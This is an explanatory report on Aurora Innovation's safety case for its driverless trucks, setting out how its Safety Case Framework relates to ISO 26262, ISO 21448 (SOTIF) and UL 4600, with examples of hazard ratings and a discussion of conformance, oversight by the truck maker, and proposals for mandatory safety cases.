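# Aurora Innovation's safety case and the standards UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF)

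## What do the three standards ask for, and what is Aurora's safety case?

Aurora Innovation is an American company that develops the Aurora Driver, a self-driving system for heavy trucks. The system combines sensors, computers, software and data services, and Aurora fits it to Class 8 tractors, the heaviest class of truck on US roads. At the end of April 2025, the company began hauling freight for customers between Dallas and Houston with no human driving. When Aurora (2025) announced the service on 1 May, its trucks had covered just over 1,200 miles that way.

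In October 2025, Trucking Dive counted only five driverless trucks in Aurora's fleet. The company was still running with an observer in the cab because the truck maker Paccar, concerned about prototype parts, had requested one. Aurora launched its second-generation trucks in July 2026, by which time the Aurora Driver had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). The new trucks are to serve a ten-route network (AutoTechInsight, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks for 10 US Sun Belt routes*), and Aurora plans to have 200 of them by the end of 2026 (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026).

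Every new vehicle in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which come with test procedures and pass/fail criteria. But Beuse and Lieu (2023) noted in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, a paper they wrote for Aurora, that none of those standards specifically covered the performance of an automated driving system. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) still treated such rules as something to come. Aurora therefore has to decide for itself when a truck is safe enough to run without a driver, and it uses a safety case to do so. Three voluntary standards, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, bear on that work.

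### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Beuse and Lieu take their definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard. Nuclear, aviation, rail and oil companies used safety cases long before developers of self-driving trucks did. Engineers start with a top-level claim and repeatedly divide it into subclaims, until each is narrow enough for a test result, a written procedure or an audit report to support it.

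Beuse and Lieu give an example from Aurora's argument. The top claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five broad claims support it, including G5, which is that the enterprise is trustworthy. Under G5, subclaim G5.1.1.1.3 is that Aurora continually reviews the prevailing industry standards and best practices and documents its adherence to them. The evidence might be a procedure for surveying newly published standards, a library of the ones Aurora has identified, and a record of how it conforms to each.

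That subclaim is one of the places where the safety case draws on outside standards, but it doesn't name any. Beuse and Lieu say the omission is deliberate, because choosing the standards is part of the work the claim covers and Aurora can retire an outdated standard without rewriting the argument. This flexibility also makes the subclaim less informative to outside readers. On its own, it could be true of both a company that follows ISO 26262 closely and one that has carefully documented where it departs from the standard.

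To explain why it makes a safety case instead of relying on its driving record alone, Aurora (2021) cited an estimate from the research organization RAND. Showing reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles are well under one percent of even the low end. Aurora also pointed out that, with this method, a change to the software or hardware would mean driving all the miles again. These points show why a developer that wants to launch within a few years needs other evidence, though they don't show that a safety case is a reliable substitute.

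### What each standard governs

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. It requires engineers to work out in advance what harm a malfunction could cause and what the design must do about it. One example is the failure of a truck's steering computer at 65 miles an hour, the Aurora Driver's usual cruising speed. Aurora's design includes redundant steering and computing, so that a second system can keep control while the truck pulls out of traffic.

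ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken. These include hazards from performance limits and foreseeable misuse. Aurora's safety report gives the example of a truck hauling a windmill blade. If the developers had never considered such a load, the software might fail to track it properly even with every sensor working, and the self-driving truck might then behave unsafely. Aurora adds that its system has encountered such oversized loads and can handle them. The redundancy that protects the truck with the failed steering computer is little help here, because a backup computer running the same software would make the same error.

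UL 4600 applies to the safety case itself. A safety case could include excellent evidence about steering failures and odd loads but omit who inspects the truck before it leaves the terminal, or how a firefighter can tell after a crash that the truck will not move again. The argument would then be incomplete even if all the evidence were sound. UL 4600 gives an assessor a repeatable way to look for such gaps, both during design and throughout the rest of the product's life.

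Philip Koopman, an engineer and a principal contributor to UL 4600, calls it an umbrella framework for other standards in his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a page of unofficial answers that he updated in September 2021. He expects most developers to use either ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety. UL 4600 is compatible with both but requires neither. It is meant to ensure that whatever standards a team uses together produce an acceptably safe system. If Koopman is right, a developer could in principle conform to UL 4600 without using ISO 26262, and one that had met every requirement of ISO 26262 could still have an incomplete safety case.

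UL 4600 sets no pass/fail level of performance, such as a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. Koopman stresses that it also does not prescribe a technology or a design. Developers may leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle. The assessor, who must be independent but may work for the developer, mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether its claims trace through to evidence. Beuse and Lieu acknowledge that the developer remains responsible for defining how safe is "acceptably safe". A developer could therefore, in theory, argue thoroughly for too low a standard of safety, and a check on thoroughness alone might not expose the problem.

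All three standards are voluntary in the United States. Beuse and Lieu want safety cases to stay voluntary too, because they think a legal mandate would turn an introspective exercise into box-checking, with engineers writing for the regulator. That is a real danger, but without a mandate the public depends heavily on what each company chooses to disclose, and it is easy to use language loosely. People say a company "follows the standard" whether it has borrowed a method from the standard, aligned its processes with it, concluded from its own assessment that it conforms, or paid an outsider to confirm this. Only outside confirmation gives the public a check that does not rest on the company's own judgment.

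### The Safety Case Framework

Aurora derives its individual safety cases from a master set of claims called the Safety Case Framework. Aurora's website for the framework shows the five claims directly under the top one. The right-hand column below draws on the company's explanations of what belongs under each claim.

| Claim | What Aurora asserts | Examples of what belongs under it |
|---|---|---|
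| G1 Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | Design, engineering and testing, including rare driving situations |
| G2 Fail-safe | The vehicle is acceptably safe when faults and failures occur | Fault detection, fault mitigation |
| G3 Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and corrects safety issues that pose an unreasonable risk | Safety indicators, analysis of data from the road |
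| G4 Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | Most of the cybersecurity claims |
| G5 Trustworthy | The self-driving enterprise is trustworthy | Safety culture, openness, outside review |

The five claims do not match the standards one-to-one. Work under ISO 26262 mostly supports G2, while work under ISO 21448 supports both G1, which includes performance limits, and G4, which includes foreseeable misuse. The framework also covers more than the truck. Lawyers and government-relations staff supply evidence for it, and some of its claims concern the safety management system, the company-wide policies and checks Aurora uses to manage risk.

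Aurora's safety case framework began at Uber's self-driving unit, which published versions in 2019 and 2020 and which Aurora acquired in early 2021. Aurora released its own version that August. In its announcement, Aurora called the framework the first to address both trucks and passenger cars, and described itself as the only self-driving company "currently operating in our industry" to have shared one publicly, which does not rule out Uber's earlier versions. Aurora published the top four levels of claims, and the online version is dated January 2023, more than two years before the first driverless deliveries. Outsiders can therefore see the upper part of the argument as it stood then, but not the evidence supporting it.

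Aurora calls the step from framework to safety case "tailoring". *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) compares the framework to a generic blueprint, from which Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. The claims change most when the truck runs without a human operator. Claims about hiring, training and certifying operators no longer apply, and neither does G1.4.1.4.2, which allows only qualified operators access to the vehicles and their keys. Aurora also has to add claims, because it can no longer rely on a person to take over when something breaks. It has to show that the truck can detect the fault and bring itself to a reasonably safe stop.

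Aurora's safety case needs many more claims when the vehicle has no operator. In *The lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*, Aurora (2022) put the safety case for public roads with an operator at about 200 claims and the one without an operator at almost 500. A third, for driverless trucks that customers own and run, had about 550. These counts don't measure difficulty, but they give some idea of how much more Aurora has to argue when no one is behind the wheel.

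Tailoring also let Aurora deal with a gap in UL 4600, which by design does not cover road tests of prototypes under human supervision. Aurora was running such tests when Beuse and Lieu wrote. It added its own claims about supervised testing to the framework and can switch them off when they no longer apply.

### What "closed" means

Aurora calls a safety case closed when it has resolved every applicable claim under its release process. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how a single claim is closed. The team first writes a "definition of done", which specifies the evidence that would satisfy the claim. Teams from across the company then assemble that evidence, which might include simulation results, performance on the road or proof of redundant hardware. Aurora's Safety Case Leads evaluate the submission and can ask for more evidence. The claim closes once they find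 that the evidence meets the definition. Writing the definition first makes it harder for a team under deadline to decide that whatever evidence it has is enough.

Aurora's safety report describes what the company does after testing the system against a requirement. If the system passes the tests, Aurora updates the evidence for the corresponding claim and closes the claim. If it fails, Aurora identifies and discusses the risk that the failure creates. The company may then resolve or mitigate the risk, or the Safety Review Board, a group of senior Aurora leaders responsible for safety and risk management, may accept it. The board can also approve an operation with restrictions or postpone it.

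On that description, a safety case can be closed even if the truck did not pass every test, and it may contain risks that the board knows about and has accepted. No vehicle is free of risk, and the top claim is only that the trucks are "acceptably" safe. Putting each leftover risk in front of named executives is also better than letting it be forgotten in a test log. The weakness is that the board's members run the departments whose work they are reviewing, and business and legal considerations enter the same release process. The decision to close the case is therefore the company's own judgment, made under rules it wrote.

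Before the launch, Aurora published updates on its Autonomy Readiness Measure, which tracked progress toward closing the safety case for the Dallas–Houston route. The measure reached 97% at the end of October 2024. This figure was not the probability that the trucks were safe, or the share of miles they could drive unaided. Aurora separately reported that more than 80% of commercial loads on the route required no on-site support, and it expected about 90% at launch. The company had promised not to start driverless operations until it closed the safety case. In its 2025 safety report, Aurora described itself as on the verge of closing it, and on 1 May 2025 the company confirmed that it had done so before the first regular deliveries.

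Each closure applies to a particular release in a particular operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that Aurora designed the truck to handle. When the company adds a route or changes the software or the vehicle, it must repeat the release process to make sure the safety case remains closed. The second-generation trucks had a new tractor and new computing and sensing hardware, and Aurora closed its safety case for both before launching the trucks in July 2026, as Trucks, Parts, Service's *Aurora scales driverless operations with new International LT Series trucks* reported.

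## What does Aurora take from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448?

Aurora's engineers start from hazards when they decide which requirements to write, and they later test the trucks against those requirements. Aurora uses ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 most in deciding what to require.

### From hazard to requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains the standard's supporting definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction. Engineers describe it at the level of the whole vehicle, as "the truck drifts out of its lane" rather than "a connector works loose". They then pair the hazard with a situation, such as highway traffic, and the standard's term for the pair is "hazardous event".

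In the next step, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in that situation. E4 means more than about a tenth of its operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than 90% of them could.

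The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must work to prevent or control the hazard. The standard provides a lookup table, but when all three ratings are above zero, adding them gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers write a safety goal that carries the ASIL, then derive requirements for particular hardware and software from that goal.

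The ratings in this illustrative example are not Aurora's. A truck traveling at 65 miles an hour stops responding to steering commands from its self-driving computer, although the steering wheel still works.

| | Test driver at the wheel | Nobody in the cab |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3: a crash could kill | S3 |
| Exposure | E4: the truck spends most of its time on highways | E4 |
| Controllability | C2: at least 90% of trained drivers could take the wheel in time | C3: no one can take the wheel |
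| Result | 9, ASIL C | 10, ASIL D |

The truck and the fault are the same in both columns, but the empty cab raises the ASIL. If the steering had jammed mechanically, a driver could have done little, so the rating would be D with or without one. A safety goal for the driverless truck might be that it must not leave its lane unintentionally after a steering fault. One requirement under that goal might be that a second steering channel takes over within a fixed fraction of a second. ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two components and develop each to a lower level, but only if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent, which depends largely on whether a single cause could disable both.

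Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew. The rating keeps some meaning because other motorists might still get out of the way. But for a heavy truck at highway speed, engineers would probably rate most serious hazards C3, so the rating would do little to distinguish them.

### What Aurora does about faults

In a 2018 presentation to California officials, Aurora described two safety concepts. The concept for its test vehicles was "Based on ISO 26262, but more tailored", because Aurora did not intend those vehicles for production. It relied heavily on the operator at the wheel, who could always take over. The physical controls had priority over electronic commands, and a mechanical interlock could return the vehicle's electronics to their factory configuration. Aurora used a HARA to identify situations that the vehicles should avoid or that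 operators should learn to handle. In terms of the example above, these measures protected the controllability rating.

The second concept was for production vehicles with no operator. Aurora told California that this concept would be "Developed in compliance with ISO 26262". Aurora planned to use a draft of ISO 21448 only as an "informative reference".

In its 2025 safety report, Aurora uses looser wording than in its 2018 slides, describing its behavioral safety processes as "drawing from" the two standards. A company can draw from a standard while leaving out any requirement it finds unsuitable, so the phrase commits Aurora only to using some of the methods. The change does not prove that Aurora abandoned its earlier plan. The 2018 slides described a product that did not yet exist, and Aurora may do more than it says. But readers cannot infer from "drawing from" that the trucks meet ISO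 26262.

The process Aurora describes follows the sequence in ISO 26262. Its engineers identify vehicle-level hazards, use a HARA to determine the baseline risk when a function malfunctions, and derive verifiable safety goals and requirements. The standard deals with electrical and electronic systems, but Aurora's functional safety process also covers mechanical, environmental and calibration failures, as well as failures of the safety mechanisms themselves. That makes sense because a human driver would notice a shredded tire and might notice a camera pointing the wrong way, but a driverless truck's system has to detect both.

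Aurora's fault management system detects faults by continuously running health checks on the vehicle. Each check tests a condition that must be true for normal driving, and a failed check counts as a fault. The system then selects a response that engineers specified in advance, based on the fault's severity and the state of the rest of the truck. It can also prevent the truck from starting a trip in self-driving mode. Aurora has connected its cybersecurity detection to the same system, so a suspected intrusion can trigger the same responses as a broken part.

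In Aurora's example of a tire blowout, the truck detects the damaged tire, checks what still works and pulls over when it can do so safely. Aurora calls this a "minimal risk maneuver" and the state it ends in, ideally stopped out of traffic, a "minimal risk condition". The shoulder of a busy freeway is a poor place to stop, so the truck heads for a preselected spot on a frontage road if it can. If the fault clears on the way, the truck continues its trip. Once it has stopped, it may need a remote specialist's approval to leave.

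The vehicle needs enough working equipment to reach the stopping place, so Aurora duplicates steering, computing, braking, communication, power management, energy storage and motion management. It says the separate backups have "a very small risk" of failing together for the same reason. The steering example depended on backups being independent in this way, but Aurora does not quantify the risk. Its safety report also gives no ASILs for its hazards and no target for the risk that remains after mitigation. An outside engineer can see that Aurora has a sensible process but cannot check whether it rated a steering failure ASIL D or lower.

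### Hazards when nothing has broken

Under ISO 21448, a truck with no broken parts can be dangerous because its specification may omit something the vehicle will meet on the road, or because its technology may have limits, such as a sensor's range. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns either one into dangerous behavior. Koopman and Widen give the example of a construction worker's yellow clothing. Software trained on too few people in yellow might fail to recognize the worker as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

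ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Aurora illustrates each area.

| Area | Scenarios | Aurora's example | Aurora's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and safe | A disabled vehicle on the shoulder | The truck maneuvers around it, as it does daily |
| 2 | Known and unsafe | Icy roads | Aurora does not deploy trucks when roads are icy |
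| 3 | Unknown and unsafe | A windmill blade on a truck, if developers had never considered such loads | Look for such cases, then fix or avoid them |
| 4 | Unknown and safe | A helicopter landing on the highway | Aurora expects the truck to track it and steer around it |

Aurora does this work through its Behavior Safety (BeSafe) Analysis Framework. Engineers try to move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2 by discovering them, and from Area 2 to Area 1 by finding a countermeasure. The countermeasure can be a change to the truck or a limit on where and when it drives.

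Aurora's approach to ice is an example of the second kind. Aurora controls the risk by keeping its trucks off icy roads rather than making them capable of driving on ice. ISO 21448 allows this, but someone has to enforce the limit. In the test operations described in Aurora's 2022 *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, dispatchers checked the weather along the route before each trip, and operators in the cab took over if they met conditions beyond the system's abilities. A driverless truck has no such operator. If the weather turns worse than forecast, the truck itself must detect the change, slow down or pull over (both of which are risky on ice), and contact a remote specialist.

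Areas 3 and 4 cover unknown scenarios, so any example of them becomes a known scenario once someone thinks of it. Aurora acknowledges that such cases are hard to think of, and its own examples, the windmill blade and the helicopter, are now known. Aurora did not train its software specifically on aircraft, but it "anticipates" that the software's general ability to track objects would be enough. This prediction is reasonable, but Aurora does not report having tested it.

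Aurora looks for the dangerous unknowns through guided brainstorming, road tests, track tests and simulation. It turns common events from the road into simulations and creates many variations of rare ones. For events its trucks have never encountered, it builds scenarios from a catalog of crash types compiled by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It also uses test tracks to collect data on people lying in a traffic lane, which its trucks had not encountered on public roads.

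Aurora also recreated fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, the Aurora Driver could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the crash, and Aurora concluded from its simulations that the system would have prevented all 29. This is good evidence that the truck avoids certain human mistakes, but much weaker evidence about Area 3, because a self-driving system can make mistakes that people rarely make. Koopman and Widen list cases of robotaxis dragging downed power lines along a street and driving into wet concrete, and a catalog of human crashes is unlikely to contain many such cases.

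Aurora describes BeSafe as "similar to SOTIF" and later as its "implementation of SOTIF". The second description is stronger because it implies that Aurora uses BeSafe to carry out the standard's method, but a company can implement a method without meeting every requirement attached to it. Neither phrase is a claim of conformance, whether by Aurora's own assessment or an outsider's.

Aurora also calls the result of a BeSafe analysis a "comprehensive accounting" of triggering conditions, but it can't include conditions that no one has discovered. Aurora accepts that Area 3 contributes to the remaining risk. Its safety report does not explain how the company estimates the size of that area or decides that it is small enough. One possible measure is the rate at which new scenarios with a high potential for injury turn up, which *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and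 colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, suggests tracking. If the rate falls while testing stays just as varied, developers have some reason to think that fewer such scenarios remain undiscovered.

### Are the two standards enough?

Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 "insufficient" for Levels 3 to 5 on SAE International's scale of driving automation. Aurora's trucks fall in that range because they need no human ready to take over within their operating limits. The researchers point to the probabilistic behavior of machine learning and recommend adding UL 4600 for a structured safety case and ISO 5083, a newer standard for automated driving systems, for principles for design, testing and monitoring after launch.

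Koopman and Widen identify more specific gaps. Under ISO 26262, engineers normally reduce the risk of each hazard separately, and the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks that remain. A truck could have hundreds of individually tolerable risks whose total is too high. UL 4600 highly recommends summing them. ISO 21448 allows for improvement after launch but assumes that developers will have found enough of the dangerous scenarios beforehand. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible. If most of the danger comes from a very large number of very rare events, a developer could fix each one it finds and still launch with substantial risk.

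These objections apply to relying on the two standards alone, which Aurora does not do. They matter for Aurora mainly because, even if it conformed fully to both, it would still have to support a large part of its safety case in other ways.

### The dispute over "absence of unreasonable risk"

Koopman also objects to the definition of safety that both ISO standards share, the absence of unreasonable risk. In his June 2025 talk *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, he asked his audience whether they would want to eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible. In his view, a vehicle without unreasonable risk is like the non-toxic option. It is not dangerous enough for a recall, but he thinks acceptable safety should require more.

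Koopman had set out an alternative that February in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025). Developers would have to satisfy a set of constraints instead of minimizing total risk. One constraint could be sufficiently low overall risk, and others would rule out negligent driving, illegal behavior and unfair distributions of risk. Koopman notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the San Francisco Fire Department were in the Tenderloin, a small and economically distressed district. A fleet could reduce crashes across a city and still concentrate the remaining danger on people who were already worse off. He also asks how a design team should assign a severity to blocking a fire truck when the vehicle may not have touched anyone.

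Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, keep the definition and try to make it usable. They observe that earlier publications, including Aurora's framework, left open how a company should determine that no unreasonable risk remains. They propose twelve criteria for approving a release. One compares the predicted rate of collisions at each level of severity with a benchmark derived from human drivers. Others cover traffic rules, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, vehicles that stop improperly or become stranded, cybersecurity, engineering processes and monitoring on the road.

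Waymo therefore already measures several things that Koopman fears a focus on risk will miss. For example, a stranded robotaxi counts against a release even if it has hit nobody. Their main disagreement is about what should follow from one bad result. Koopman considers a vehicle that violates a constraint not acceptably safe, however good its other results are. Waymo's senior leaders weigh the twelve criteria together, and none formally takes precedence, although single events have blocked deployments. A strong collision record could therefore compensate for a weakness elsewhere, which is the trade-off Koopman wants to prevent. His approach has its own difficulty, since someone must decide which constraints to impose and how strict to make them.

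Favarò and colleagues show which criteria Waymo considers before a launch, though they leave out its numerical targets and caution that the criteria are not sufficient on their own. Aurora's safety report refers to a "performance bar" for each release but doesn't give a comparable list of criteria or specify where the bar is. If Aurora published such a list, even without the numbers, it would be much easier to judge what the company means by "acceptably safe".

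### Who answers for the base truck?

A truck manufacturer supplies a vehicle with steering, brakes and the safety features that US regulations require, and Aurora adds the self-driving system. The two companies together develop the technical requirements and the interfaces between truck and system. When companies share development like this, ISO 26262 requires them to agree on who will do which safety work. Otherwise, each might assume that the other had analyzed a particular steering fault.

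A request from Paccar, which had made Aurora's Peterbilt trucks, briefly exposed this division in May 2025. Less than three weeks after the driverless launch, Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat. *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) attributed the request to "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, cited nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case and maintained that safe operation did not require an observer, but Aurora agreed to the request. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) noted that Aurora owned the trucks and that Urmson did not elaborate on the parts.

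The episode shows that Paccar could get Aurora to change how it used trucks it owned, and that a closed safety case did not satisfy the manufacturer. It does not show whether the parts affected steering or braking, which company had analyzed their failures, or whether Paccar had found a specific danger. Paccar may have been worried about a hazard, liability or both.

The observer's role was ambiguous. Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the truck would still pull itself over if necessary, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene. The difference matters for a HARA, because only someone who can and will take the wheel improves controllability. It also affects how to interpret Aurora's driverless mileage. The company had counted about 6,000 driverless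 miles when it agreed to the request for an observer and more than 370,000 by April 2026. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) described driverless operation "without a partner-requested observer" as still to come, so someone was presumably in the front seat for most of those miles.

Aurora's work with Volvo shows more clearly how the companies divide the job. According to MarketBeat, Urmson said that Volvo's trucks would join the driverless fleet after Volvo had validated the vehicle-level firmware. Volvo therefore has to finish work on its own part of the truck before Aurora can remove the driver. Volvo plans to begin driverless operations in early 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

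Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that the company was not yet planning to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, though it continues to work with Aurora on a future model. Aurora instead bought International tractors for its second-generation fleet and hired Roush Industries to retrofit them. That let Aurora run trucks without the observer Paccar had wanted, but Aurora presumably also had to do more itself to show that the base truck is fit to run with nobody inside.

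## How far does the framework follow UL 4600, and does Aurora claim conformance?

Aurora had a representative on the panel that approved UL 4600 and has adapted parts of the standard, but it has not publicly claimed conformance. An assessor using UL 4600 might find safety work that neither Aurora nor the truck maker has covered.

### Who wrote the standard

Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit that develops safety standards, started the project after an April 2018 event where Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, gave a talk on autonomous vehicles. A month earlier, an Uber prototype had struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* identifies Koopman as the lead technical contributor. He was then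 Edge Case Research's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

A panel of 31 experts voted on the text of UL 4600 after receiving hundreds of comments. The panel included members from Aurora, Uber, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety. Underwriters Laboratories published the first edition on 1 April 2020.

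Uber had released its own safety case framework more than eight months earlier. Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety for self-driving vehicles, joined the UL 4600 panel early and told Mobility Engineering that Uber had "a lot to contribute" because of that work. Beuse now leads safety at Aurora, which inherited the framework. Because the framework and the standard developed side by side, a resemblance between them does not show that anyone built the framework to satisfy UL 4600. For example, both use safety performance indicators, metrics that give early warning of rising risk. Aurora claims in G3.1 that it measures these indicators and uses them to monitor safety.

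### What conformance involves

The first edition of UL 4600 has 281 pages, most of them listing things a developer might forget. Each clause contains a requirement followed by more specific prompts, each labeled mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Some prompts are as specific as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tire treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Developers need to address only the prompts that matter for their vehicle.

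Because of these labels, two companies could do different work and both conform to UL 4600. For example, summing the leftover risks is only highly recommended.

Conformance to UL 4600 requires the development team to assess the technical substance using its own experts, and then an independent assessor to audit the safety case. The first edition called the team's review a "self-audit", and the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), renamed it a "self-assessment". Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm as the independent assessor, but an employee is allowed, so a company can conform without an outside review.

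A company that conforms receives no special certificate. Koopman explains in his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessment report states how far the company has met the requirements, without revealing the contents of the safety case. The company doesn't have to publish the report. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that once the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Aurora could therefore have passed such an assessment without telling anyone, though that seems unlikely because it has publicized its other outside reviews.

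UL (2020) excluded acceptable risk levels and the ethics of release decisions from UL 4600, so even confirmed conformance would not show that Aurora's Safety Review Board was right to accept a particular leftover risk.

A separate panel that had been working on a trucking standard, UL 4600-2, merged with the main UL 4600 panel, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. The third edition, published in March 2023, added autonomous trucking to the scope by including examples specific to trucking, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). This removes any doubt that the standard covers a product like Aurora's. Beuse and Lieu's 2023 paper on how Aurora adapts UL 4600 cites the second edition, which predates the change.

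### How Aurora adapts it

Aurora's clearest adaptation is the set of claims it added for road tests with a person supervising, which UL 4600 does not cover. Other guidance was available for these claims, including a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing test operators from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. Aurora's *Out on the Road* (2021) described its operator program as including initial training and periodic evaluations, both key parts of the AVSC and SAE practices.

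These claims are still useful now that Aurora runs trucks without drivers. The third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), still assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. But California's new rules for heavy autonomous trucks require companies to begin with a safety driver and to submit a structured safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026) reports that Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the first permits to test trucks under those rules in August 2026. Aurora therefore has to start in California with supervised operation, which UL 4600 does not cover.

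Claim G5.1.1.1.3, on Aurora's continual review of standards, applies more generally. The third edition of UL 4600 makes a convenient hypothetical example of how the evidence might fit together:

1. Aurora's procedure for surveying new publications picks up the edition in March 2023.
2. Staff add it to the library of standards that Aurora has identified.
3. They decide whether and how to adapt it, and record how Aurora conforms.
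4. Engineers trace the relevant parts to requirements for the truck. The prompt about tire treads might lead to a requirement to detect dark debris at a certain distance, and then to a test.

The fourth step falls under G1, the claim about normal driving, rather than G5. Beuse and Lieu expect evidence there of how standards lead to requirements, and they say the pieces substantiate the claim only when tied together. This step is the most valuable part of the chain, because a library and a conformance record could both be in good order without having changed the truck. It may also be the hardest to manage, because whoever owns a claim about standards may have no authority over the engineers who write the requirements. Beuse and Lieu want a single owner for each claim but acknowledge that this is difficult when the work crosses departments.

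UL 4600 went through three editions in three years, so a claim that named the 2020 edition would have needed rewriting twice. But because Aurora's claim names no standards, outsiders can't tell whether the company's library contains UL 4600, which edition it uses or which clauses it has set aside.

Aurora could remove most of that drawback without changing the claim by publishing the library, with the edition of each standard and the degree of conformance it has found. UL 4600's own assessment reports show that a company can describe conformance without giving away its designs. Beuse and Lieu themselves recommend a comprehensive report that explains the argument and puts the evidence in context, and they believe every company in the field should openly share its safety case. Aurora has published the top levels of its framework and a general safety report, which is more than many companies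 do but still some way short of what they recommend.

### Should safety cases be mandatory?

Beuse and Lieu opposed mandatory safety cases partly because they feared box-checking and expected enforcement to reduce the cases' value further. Lawmakers have since moved toward mandates. In February, Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that a House panel had advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill on autonomous vehicles. California adopted its rules in April 2026.

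Critics have raised different objections to the bill's requirement for a safety case. The law firm Sidley points out in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that federal vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms", whereas the bill relies on words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately". This is almost the opposite of Aurora's worry about box-checking, because a requirement that vague would be hard to enforce as a checklist. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected in Smart Cities Dive that companies would not have to submit their safety cases to the regulator routinely.

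Aurora has described the SELF DRIVE Act and a second bill as creating "a national framework for the safe deployment of AVs" that addresses safety cases, among other issues. That description is more favorable than one would expect from a company firmly opposed to a mandate. Aurora may have changed its mind, or it may want the rest of the legislation enough to accept the safety case provisions.

### Comparing the framework with the standard

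In 2021, two researchers in Japan compared the 2020 version of Uber's framework with UL 4600, although Uber had never claimed that the framework conformed. They expressed the framework's conformance as ratios and also analyzed the structure of its argument.

Any such ratio depends partly on judgment, because someone has to decide whether a broadly worded claim covers a specific requirement. A count also gives a minor omission the same weight as a serious one. Ratios from 2021 can't be used to score Aurora's current safety case, because Aurora has since widened the framework to cover both trucks and passenger cars, and UL 4600 has also changed.

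The third edition of UL 4600 includes human contributions to safety outside normal operation, such as maintenance, and these are a good thing to look for in Aurora's own argument. If a truck's brake linings are wearing out, a driver might notice during a pre-trip check or feel the change on the road. In a driverless truck, the system's health checks might catch the problem, but some kinds of wear may produce no signal that the computer monitors. The safety case then has to argue that a qualified person inspects the brakes often enough, knows what to look for and can keep the truck from leaving. Without that argument, the claim that the truck is safe when faults occur depends on an unstated assumption that someone finds the faults the sensors miss.

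A company that inspects its trucks carefully could still have this gap in its safety case. UL 4600 requires the company to justify its inspection schedule as well as carry it out, because an assessor needs to see why the schedule is adequate.

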